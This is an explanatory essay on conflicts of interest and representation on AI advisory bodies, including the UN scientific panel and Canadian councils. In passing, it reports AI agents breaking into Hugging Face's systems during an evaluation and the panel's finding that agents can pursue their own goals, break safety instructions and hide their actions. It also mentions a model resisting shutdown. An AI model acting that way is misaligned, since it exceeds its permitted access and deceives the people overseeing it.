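Rishi Sunak, who hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit as Prime Minister, became a senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, while still a member of Parliament. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted such jobs, told him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office, a ban that ended in July 2026. It also told him not to use privileged information from his time in office, and set no end date for that condition. Sunak said he would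 give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

George Osborne, the Chancellor of the Exchequer from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. British rules require former ministers to get clearance for new jobs, and ban them from lobbying, for two years after they leave office. That period had ended long before, so Osborne needed no clearance. But a former minister's contacts probably stay valuable after the ban ends, because friendships with officials and other politicians can last much longer than two years, and a company dealing with governments might want them.

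Such moves could affect AI committees if a minister hoping for a job in the industry appointed people the industry likes, or if a former minister recommended names to old colleagues. No evidence has emerged that either man did either of these things, and Sunak's summit took place almost two years before he took the jobs. Both now belong to the circle Mills described, in which the same people know the government and the companies from the inside.

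### Shared funders on a British taskforce

The best-known complaint about shared funders also concerned Sunak's government. In 2023, it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to study the risks of the most advanced models and help prepare the summit. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated four people connected with the taskforce and described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest". It cited ties to technology companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

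Two of the four had close links to the movement. David Krueger, an AI researcher, had received about $2.3 million in grants from its funders, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, then the largest of them. Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was one of its technical advisers and shared a home with its executive director. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published the grant.

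The other two had business ties. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had founded an institute in Montreal that received about $10 million from Google in three grants.

The Citizens argued that money from these sources explained why the summit concentrated on distant catastrophes instead of present harms such as biased algorithms and disinformation. Much of the report consists of unanswered questions, such as how Christiano's links had "helped him". It also doesn't distinguish between a funder changing a researcher's beliefs and a funder supporting someone who already held them. The second is at least as likely, since foundations look for people who share their concerns. The distinction matters less to the case against networks,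 because if officials recruit mainly from one funder's grantees, the committee will lean towards that funder's concerns either way.

The taskforce replied briefly in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported that the department did not respond when asked what this meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

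The government could have given a better answer by pointing out that few people in 2023 knew how to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Most had learned it at an AI company or with money from a handful of foundations, so a taskforce with that job was bound to have members with those ties. Its advisory board also included people from elsewhere, such as Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. On this view, critics should instead focus on the ministers who decided that the taskforce would study catastrophic risks. But people in the same network may have advised the ministers on that decision as well as on the appointments.

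### The G7 lunch

On 17 June 2026, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, with about a dozen technology executives. The lunch was closed to the public and produced no binding commitments, which made it closer to an elite forum than to a committee, but the guests discussed what kind of international body should oversee AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to two people who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing AI.

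Austin Sarat, a political scientist at Amherst College, saw the lunch as an example of Mills's theory. In *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World's New "Power Elite"* (The Fulcrum, 2026), he wrote that Mills would not have been surprised to see AI executives trying to act as public decision-makers. But he thought Mills would have been surprised by how openly they did so, and by the willingness of presidents and prime ministers to be seen treating them as equals.

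The comparison works only in part. Sarat himself observed that nobody from the military attended the lunch, although Mills counted military leaders as one of the three groups in his elite. Mills also described people who moved between top posts, whereas the executives and politicians at the lunch mostly held different kinds of power and had to bargain with each other. According to Constantin, some of the companies had spent the previous month fighting their own governments. The executives were also rivals with different plans.

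Domhoff's account fits the lunch better. If governments create a coalition or a testing forum, they will start from proposals by the companies it would oversee. The proposals may still be good, and a company that asks for international testing is inviting scrutiny. But people who help design a body can influence who sits on it, and unions, consumer groups and poorer countries had no comparable lunch at which to propose a design.

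### Answering the objections

The argument about networks concerns the committee as a group and does not require any member to have done wrong. Every member could be honest and able, and the committee could still lack anyone who would ask an obvious question. Defenders of these appointments often call such criticism guilt by association, which is fair when a critic treats a tie as proof of wrongdoing. In a statement that Engelbrecht-Bogdanov quoted, for example, a campaigner said that Snabe's appointment "undoubtedly violates" the Commission's ethics rules, before the Ombudsman had ruled on anything.

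Another objection is that criticism of elite networks turns into conspiracy theory, and it sometimes does. The Bilderberg organisers say that their meeting passes no resolutions and takes no votes. The Wire referred to "the decisions it makes" and claimed that governments and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, endorse them, but it didn't name any. Such claims do harm, because stories about a hidden group that runs the world have a long antisemitic history. They also distract from the more plausible argument made by Mills and by Richardson and colleagues, who describe people who act openly, for ordinary reasons, and mostly believe they are doing good. A conspiracy theorist can treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, but critics who blame shared habits and narrow recruitment have to produce evidence of them, and can usually find some in public records.

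The hardest objection to answer is that any experienced person has ties. A rule against them would leave committees with only inexperienced or isolated people. Critics of networks have ties too, often to one another and to the same charities. The four groups that wrote to the Commission about Snabe, for example, regularly work together. It is therefore unreasonable to demand members without connections, but still reasonable to demand members whose connections differ. If ten people on a committee have worked for ten unrelated organisations, each can notice what the others take for granted. If all ten depend on the same two companies or foundations, nobody may be able to, even though the number of ties is the same.

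### What a critic has to show

To show that a network has narrowed a committee's advice, a critic needs to establish several things beyond the fact that the members were invited to the same event.

One assumption behind this criticism is that the members' ties are unusual. If a third of all qualified AI researchers have taken money from one foundation, a committee on which a third of the members have done so shows no bias in selection. Critics rarely compare members with the other people who were qualified. The Citizens, for example, listed the ties of four people without saying how common such ties were among others who could have done the work.

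The critic must then show that the tied members agree on something that equally qualified outsiders dispute. Researchers funded by the effective altruism movement may all take catastrophic risk seriously, but so do many researchers it has never funded. A stronger case would identify suitable candidates with another view and show that the officials passed them over or never looked for them. An open call produces a list of applicants that could settle the point, but an appointment like Snabe's leaves no such list, so the Commission has good reason to publish how it chose him.

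Finally, the outlook has to affect what the committee does. The political scientist Robert Dahl set a similar test in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), partly a reply to Mills. He said that anyone who claims that an elite rules must find decisions on which it disagreed with other groups, and show that it regularly got its way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the powerful can also keep a question from being put to a vote. Both points are right, and an AI committee usually keeps enough records to test for both kinds of power. A researcher can look for disputes that the well-connected members won, and for proposals that outsiders submitted and the committee never discussed.

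Snabe's blueprint would be a good document to try this on. The Commission has asked for public comments on it and has yet to decide which recommendations to accept. Researchers could compare the text with Siemens's published lobbying positions and with what unions, small companies and consumer groups ask for in their comments. If its recommendations match Siemens's positions wherever these groups disagree with the company, with no reasons given, the critics will have much better evidence than Snabe's list of board seats.

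## The case for independent scientists

Giving the seats to independent scientists is appealing partly because researchers would have less reason to compare a committee's advice with a company's lobbying positions if no member worked for a company. Supporters mostly have in mind a scientific assessment panel that would establish what AI can do, what harm it causes and how certain anyone can be about either, so that governments can debate policy from the same facts.

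Most readers of such a panel's reports cannot check them. An official in a finance ministry cannot find out whether a model resisted being shut down in a laboratory test, and so has to decide whom to believe. On this view, scientists earn trust by knowing the subject and having nothing to gain from the answer. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of a network of science academies, allegations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel is.

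Independence from industry matters because companies hold much of the evidence, and a panel of their employees would be using it to judge their own employers' products. Maria Ressa, one of the UN panel's two co-chairs, said at the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* in July 2026 that 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector. She added that outsiders see only what the developers choose to share.

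At the same briefing, the other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave a different argument for distance from governments. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences. His example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments argue over the executive summary. If a panel makes no recommendations, governments have less to gain from rewriting its text.

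A journalist objected that the IPCC had also spent its early years explaining the science, and that it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the UN had set up a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states could seek agreement on policy. Scientists could also argue for policies elsewhere in their own names, as he and Ressa both do. But a reader who has watched a panel member campaign for a policy may doubt that member's summary of the evidence.

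It is also hard to separate facts from recommendations. Ressa told the journalists that the report's strongest claim about direction was that governance should move from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them. That is close to policy advice. Even a definition can be contentious. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the panel's account of what AI is. Scientists may be the best judges of how likely a harm is, but deciding which harm is most urgent also involves values.

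### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

When the UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is an inside account by Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to offer the panel some administrative guidance and to have a greater say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement on protecting the panel from large technology companies, but the resolution the General Assembly adopted in August 2025 does not bar their employees, and the UN is the only employer whose staff it excludes.

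The resolution directed the Secretary-General to weigh the applicants' expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and the balance of regions and sexes, and to give "due consideration" to government nominees. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English, for an unpaid post.

The lack of pay probably affects who can serve. According to the first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), members held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day in-person meeting in about three months. That is easier for someone whose employer, such as a company or a rich university, can count the work as part of the job than for someone who has to fit it around a full teaching load.

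Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, namely the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men. The commentator Kahl adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed safeguards, including recusal, where it thought them necessary.

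The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026. It filled two posts on another UN body that day without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN information centre UNRIC, reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

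The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She criticised no individual member in the remarks UNRIC reported, and two American professors have seats, so different members would probably not have changed her government's mind. The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, also thought the panel unnecessary, but because it duplicated the work of UNESCO and the ITU. Independence can make a panel's findings more believable, but it does not persuade people who think the panel should not exist. The American objection matters most in practice because the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's figures.

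Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and saw a potential conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, who is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank. He manages part of the bank's AI work rather than the bank itself. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Sberbank develops its own language models, so he has ties to both an AI developer and a state. A strict supporter of independent scientists would object to both ties, though neither is evidence that he has slanted the panel's work.

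The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could register its complaint only by abstaining on the entire list. Such a vote shows that governments accept a panel, but it is a poor check on any one member. The officials who draw up the list have to vet individual members, and they do so in private.

### What the limit of two allows

The UN panel has 40 seats and allows at most two members per nationality and two per affiliation, so its members must come from at least 20 countries and 20 organizations. But the affiliation limit applies equally to universities and companies, so 20 AI companies could fill the panel with two employees each. All 20 companies could be American, as long as no more than two of the 40 employees shared a nationality.

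The members of the UN committee have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Most work at universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum allowed, and no company has more than one.

Oweke counted four members, a tenth of the panel, with primary posts at large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The UN lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none of them took up an American place. The rule on nationality therefore limits the number of Americans but not the number of people who work for American companies or universities. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and the Latvian and Senegalese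 members teach at Princeton.

Four people cannot outvote 36, but they could have more influence than their number suggests, because few of the others will know as much about how the largest models work, and colleagues may leave a technical passage to whoever understands it best. Oweke also notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. A member who still works at such a company takes a risk by signing a finding that embarrasses it.

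So far, the company members have not made the panel timid. In September, it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents being evaluated by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the conclusion that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. None of the four company members works for OpenAI, but the finding was about training methods in general and reflected poorly on their own industry.

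Oweke's count leaves out other commercial ties. Román Orús, a Spanish physicist, co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer, and Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud business. Some members are also close to governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

The UN's main protection against such ties is that each member, who has the status of a UN "expert on mission", has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise should stop a ministry or company from dictating a paragraph, but it does less to stop members from favoring their employers without being told to.

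### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the panel released its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust, because readers had no way to check it. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) did not doubt the members' integrity, and wrote that the gaps they had found were not evidence of capture.

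They first pointed out that no declarations of interests had been published. The UN General Assembly had extended members' duty to disclose interests to their whole terms, but it did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. By contrast, the rules for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel call for public declarations (European Commission, 2025). If Kahl's account of the UN's vetting is right, the UN does examine its members' interests, but privately. This secrecy also disadvantages members, since a researcher with a possible conflict of interest gets no public credit for declaring it.

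The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder. The panel named them but did not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. The General Assembly had asked that voluntary contributions be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names only partly meets that request, because it doesn't show whether a donor paid for one workshop or half the budget.

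Tucker and colleagues showed how easy disclosure can be. They stated below their article that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation had funded work at their laboratory. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that they had received money from the Omidyar Network. The panel and a website that criticised it therefore shared a funder, which did not prevent the criticism.

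Another complaint was that the panel had not explained its priorities. Tucker and colleagues thought the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. They wrote that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members.

The report's structure gives this only partial support. Of the eight headings for its main evidence, one covers capabilities that are outpacing efforts to measure and govern them and another covers AI agents, but the others include the concentration of power, unequal access, damage to a shared sense of reality, and human rights. Still, the headings do not show how the members chose or ranked the subjects. It is also unclear how the panel chose the subjects of its briefs. Ressa said that members had discussed one on children, but the first to appear was about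 loss of control, one of Bengio's main concerns. The Hugging Face incident was a good reason to put that subject first, and a short published explanation would have made clear whether that was the panel's reason.

Tucker and colleagues also wanted the panel to show where its members disagreed. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa said that with 40 scientists to satisfy, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most negotiation. She presented the result as the minimum on which everyone agreed. Agreement among people from China, Russia, Ukraine's European allies and the United States makes a finding more convincing. But a minister deciding how much to spend on precautions may also need to know if, say, a third of the panel thought a risk was much greater than the text suggests.

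Choosing independent members for a panel does not by itself give them independent evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but critics rightly point out that its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. For example, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, traces the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to two Anthropic web pages and a post by a partner in Anthropic's programme. The panel may have had nothing better, since few outsiders could test the model.

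The panel can better answer concerns about government interference. The resolution gives governments no power to approve the panel's report, although Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the text, as they do with the IPCC's summary. The panel states in its disclaimer that it had full discretion over the content, and the UN has since confirmed that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

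The independence of the panel's staff is more doubtful. Governments had been unwilling to put the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of supporting the panel, according to Oweke, but the office now coordinates the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want the two firmly separated, because the office has its own policy aims. The panel has partly done this by having its editing and drafting staff report to its members on content.

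### Ties to funders

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had assessed the work of OpenAI and Anthropic and had close ties to donors who had financed the companies. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN could acknowledge a conflict of interest simply by confirming that a member had declared one. The conflict would be more serious if the member had hidden an interest, or had helped to write about a company in which they had a stake.

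If a researcher's donor owns shares in an AI company and funds grants out of the profits, the researcher's future funding may rise and fall with the company's value. An ordinary declaration of the researcher's jobs and shareholdings would miss this, because the shares belong to the donor. A researcher supported by a foundation that once gave money to the company, and that funds the researcher separately, gains nothing when the company does well.

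Published declarations that covered research funding would let readers tell these cases apart. By early December, the panel appeared to have published neither declarations nor its rules of procedure. On the day the members were appointed, Britain's representative had urged them to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The General Assembly had not specified these rules. At the IPCC, all member governments meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. At the UN panel, Oweke explains, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them, so they regulate their own interests along with everyone else's.

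### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chaired an earlier assessment, with a very different structure, that became the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. According to the report, Britain commissioned him to lead the assessment after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

Nobody elected Bengio as chair, and there was no open call for the advisory panel. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN each supplied a representative to advise him. Several were officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI, and one, Hiroaki Kitano, was chief technology officer of Sony, according to the UK government's announcement. Formally, this panel was closer to governments than the UN's panel is. But its members only gave advice, while Bengio had authority over the report's scope and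 chose its writers and senior advisers, according to Kahl.

A single chair can work quickly, and anyone who thinks the report neglects a subject knows whom to ask. With 40 members and a negotiated text, it is harder to tell who is responsible. But with a single chair, much depends on one person's judgement, and on how well the commissioning government has checked that person's other roles.

Kahl describes several of these. In April 2025, the British government announced that it would give Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to support the report. Bengio also sits on an advisory board for the government's Alignment Project, which funds research on AI safety and has awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. A minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing who gets grants. Officials assessed conflicts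 of interest before awarding the Mila contract but have not published the assessment. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio, and the evidence does not support allegations.

Another problem is that the two assessments involve some of the same people. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the second. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, advised on the first and is a member of the second, and Amandeep Gill represented the UN on the first and coordinates the secretariat of the second. If both reach the same conclusion, that may be because the evidence is strong, but a government should not treat it as confirmation from two unconnected groups.

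### A stricter test for members

Before the General Assembly settled the panel's rules, three researchers at Oxford proposed limits on who could serve. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the main report. They would exclude current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who received significant pay from either, but not former employees.

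The proposal was meant to keep the companies' knowledge available to the committee. Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would supply the committee with material, and up to three people in each group could have ties to industry or civil society. That is at most 12 of the 60 to 80 experts, or 15 to 20 percent, which is a larger share than the four company researchers have on the actual panel. But those 12 would not write the final summary. Companies and civil society would also have separate advisory councils, which could comment on drafts.

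Under this test, the UN would have had to reject the four company researchers, as well as Neznamov and Orús. The bar on government employees would be harder to apply. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and in some countries professors at public universities are civil servants. Read literally, the bar would exclude people most readers would consider independent.

The strict entry test came with a large concession to governments. A council of 40 member states would approve both the list of experts and the finished report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, and a two-thirds majority of 27 could change the text. Morse and colleagues thought that governments would take more notice of a report they had approved, and that a two-thirds vote would be quicker than the consensus the IPCC needs. However, the voting rule would also let governments change findings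 because they were embarrassing.

The UN made the opposite choice, admitting members with ties but giving governments no control over what they write. A panel could combine parts of both approaches by keeping company and government employees off the group that drafts the summary, using their knowledge in working groups, and publishing without any government's approval. This would best fit the reasons for wanting independent scientists, provided the UN could find enough good ones.

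Even this arrangement would not address the ties that Ahmed reported, because the Oxford test covers salaries and consulting fees but not research grants. A professor whose grants came from an investor in Anthropic would pass. The arrangement also would not give the members better evidence, because for that they would need access to the models, which the EU's AI Office can demand but the UN's panel cannot.

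## The case for seats for affected groups and poorer countries

A panel of scientists with no commercial ties could still have no member who has lost a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm, and none from a country too poor to train its own models. Advocates of seats for such people argue that those affected know things experts don't, so a committee without them gives worse advice. Advocates also argue that people have a right to a say in decisions that shape their lives, whether or not they know more than anyone else.

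Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that Alex Tveit, who co-founded a Canadian charity, criticised a government task force on AI in 2025 for leaving communities out. He said this was unjust and also risked producing "brittle" policies. These complaints call for different remedies. Careful research into what communities need might make policies less brittle, but it wouldn't give communities a say. A seat would, even if their representative told the committee nothing new.

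### What experience adds

Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing simulated self-driving cars on the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The cars ran the friend over, and when Treviranus later tested versions with more training, they did so with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs in the data moved forwards.

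This came out without the friend having a committee seat, but only because someone thought of testing her case. A committee that relies on witnesses may not realize there is anything to ask about wheelchairs, even though it knows to ask Nvidia about chips.

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge argued that this kind of gap sometimes justifies a seat. She thought descriptive representation had drawbacks, which its benefits outweigh only in some circumstances. One is mistrust, because people with reason to distrust officials speak more openly to someone who shares their background. Another is when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning too new or neglected for political parties to have taken positions on them. A representative then has to work out the group's interests during the discussion, which is easier for someone who has lived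 as its members do. One of her examples was Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, who spotted and fought an obscure measure to renew a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag.

Many interests in AI have not yet been formed into clear political demands. At the first meeting of a federal council on AI and labour in 2026, the Canadian Union of Public Employees asked for a ban on emotion recognition at work and on monitoring workers during breaks and in washrooms. A committee of computer scientists might never have raised the issue of washroom monitoring.

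Mansbridge's two other circumstances have less to do with knowledge. Seating members of a group that others have considered unfit to rule can weaken that belief, and it can make a government more acceptable to people it used to exclude. She also argued that the number of seats a group needs depends on whether a body discusses or votes. One or two members may be enough to raise a concern in discussion, although a larger number will be heard more easily. A body that settles conflicts of interest by voting needs members of each group in proportion to the group's size. Most AI advisory councils mainly discuss, so her argument supports a few well-chosen seats on them and does not require them to mirror the whole population.

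### A right to a say

The argument from rights usually starts from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. A committee on AI could not seat everyone AI affects, so its organisers would have to favour those who have the most to lose and the least chance of protecting themselves by other means.

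The principle also applies only to decisions. If a scientific panel is estimating how often a hiring program rejects qualified women, women have no right to have their opinions averaged into the estimate, although they may know where to look for errors. They have a much stronger claim to a say when a regulator decides how many wrongful rejections to allow. An advisory council falls between the two because it only recommends whose losses a government should accept.

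Indigenous peoples have a more specific claim, because Article 18 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them the right to take part in decisions that affect their rights through representatives they choose themselves. A 2021 Canadian law commits the government to implementing the declaration. Appointing a First Nations expert, however qualified, does not meet the Article 18 standard if a minister makes the choice.

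### Canada's task force

Canadians argued about these issues twice in just over a year. On 26 September 2025, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, announced an AI Strategy Task Force to advise him on rewriting the national strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) gave the members October, which it called a "national sprint", to consult their networks on eight themes and come back with ideas. The public had the same month to answer an online questionnaire.

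Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the Canadian Press that the group was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies", as CKOM reported. By their listed posts, 11 of the eventual 28 members worked for companies and another led a technology industry group, which made industry the largest bloc, though not a majority. The division of work leaned further towards adoption, with ten members working on adoption, commercialisation or the growth of Canadian "champions" and four on safety and public trust. One of those four was the chief AI officer of Cohere, which develops AI models.

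Scassa, in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, also complained that the task force had no experts on labour or the environment. The first list of 26 names, printed in BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*, supports her on labour, since it lacks the CUPE researcher who appears, along with a student, on the government's later list. The researcher's addition weakens her complaint about labour, but not her objection to the method. Asking members to consult their own networks sounded to her "a lot like insider networking", and she doubted that conversations between private citizens would leave records obtainable under the Access to Information Act. If she was right, outsiders could not find out whom the members had asked.

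Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told the Canadian Press that he liked the urgency because Canada had always been slow to adopt new technology. But he too thought the membership leaned towards industry, and he wondered who would speak up for education. He suggested that the next great Canadian success might come from a nurse who works out how to reorganise health care around AI. This example illustrates the argument from knowledge in a form that a government keen on growth could accept.

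Solomon had expected complaints. When he announced the list, he said "It ain't going to be perfect" and that the goal was to be effective and open. He thought the group was balanced in "all sorts of ways", and defended the short deadline by saying that governments too often suffer from "committee-itis".

Civil society groups, meaning organisations outside government and business, objected. In October 2025 the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) published an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, which asked the government to extend the consultation to February, rewrite the survey and reconstitute the task force. The signatories, who numbered more than 160 according to CJME, refused to take part in the meantime because they did not want to "participate in and validate" a process whose result they thought the government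 had already settled. In January 2026 they opened their own "People's Consultation", with submissions due by 15 March. The BCCLA (2026) complained that the official survey put economic benefits first and that AI, not public officials, was assessing the answers. Only three of the survey's 26 questions concerned safety and public trust.

Solomon's director of communications, Peter Wall, replied that the task force and the survey were parts of a "broad and multi-channel" process, which also included roundtables and continuing talks with civil society and labour representatives. This is a fair answer to the charge that the government heard only from industry, but not to the complaint about power, because roundtable participants do not write the recommendations.

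Polls gave the critics some support. In an August 2025 survey by the firm Leger, 85 percent of respondents wanted governments to regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. In an online survey of 1,687 Canadians that November, 60 percent preferred a government that was sceptical of AI and tried to prevent harm, while 40 percent preferred one that supported AI for the sake of the economy. The public therefore had worries that the task force gave little room to. Neither poll measured whether people wanted the signatories of the open letter to speak for them.

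### The Prime Minister's council

The new strategy came out in June 2026, and the task force's work ended. On 2 October, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched his National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a wide mandate for the members, who are to promote AI adoption and Canadian companies, and to advise on making AI safer, protecting democracy and ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI.

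The announcement names 13 members. Five are best known for research or running research institutions: Yoshua Bengio, Sanja Fidler, Gillian Hadfield, Ajay Agrawal and Valérie Pisano. Six come from business and finance: Jordan Jacobs of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, Eric Lamarre of the consulting firm McKinsey, the former banker Louis Vachon, the pension fund executive John Graham, Michelle Zatlyn, who co-founded the internet company Cloudflare, and Patrick Pichette of the investment firm Inovia Capital, who sits ex officio. The other two are Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser, and Senator Thomas Pitfield, Carney's former principal secretary.

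Agrawal and Pichette had both served on the task force, in the group on champions and investment. Nobody from its groups on safety or education joined the council. This is some evidence of where the government looked for advisers, but not of how either man behaves. The council also has people who will raise risks, since Bengio and Hadfield both work on AI safety or governance.

Later in October, AI by All's open letter to Carney and the council, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, sorted the members by sector. It found government, academia, finance, technology, AI research and consulting well represented, but no seat clearly meant for civil society and none for Indigenous peoples, labour, disabled people or the young. The letter argues that the council lacks knowledge of matters such as how digital technology affects young people's mental health and how inequality becomes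 embedded in institutions. It also argues that more people than the council's members should answer questions of values and rights. Its main demand is that all these groups be represented, with a separate process for First Nations, Inuit and Métis "on a Nation-to-Nation basis".

The letter's description of the council matches the official list. But its web page showed zero signatures in mid-October, so the letter is no evidence of how many Canadians or organisations agree with it. The 2025 letter, with its published list of names, is much better evidence that organised groups wanted a larger role.

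The government's best defence is that it has created other councils for some of these people. CUPE says the AI and Labour Advisory Council includes representatives of 12 unions, along with the secretary of state for labour, a senator and Solomon. Ministers named a 12-member council on AI and culture on 19 November, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). Its members come from bodies such as the Directors Guild of Canada, Music Publishers Canada and the First Nations Information Governance Centre, and the membership will rotate. A year earlier, a coalition of cultural groups had told members of Parliament that it was disappointed to have no place on the task force, so the complaint evidently had some effect.

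Specialist councils let people talk about what they know best, but somebody else deals with questions that cross the councils' boundaries. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that Carney will help set the National Council's agenda, with particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap. A union can tell the labour council what automation is doing to clerical jobs. If the National Council then discusses whether to subsidise the companies selling that automation, the Prime Minister may be present but no union will be. Ministers remain accountable for the decisions, according to the announcement, but they will have heard the National Council's discussion more directly than the labour council's.

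### Countries that arrive late

Poorer countries make the same complaint about international bodies. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's temporary advisory body on AI, compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. Many of those 118 governments saw the rules only after others had finished writing them.

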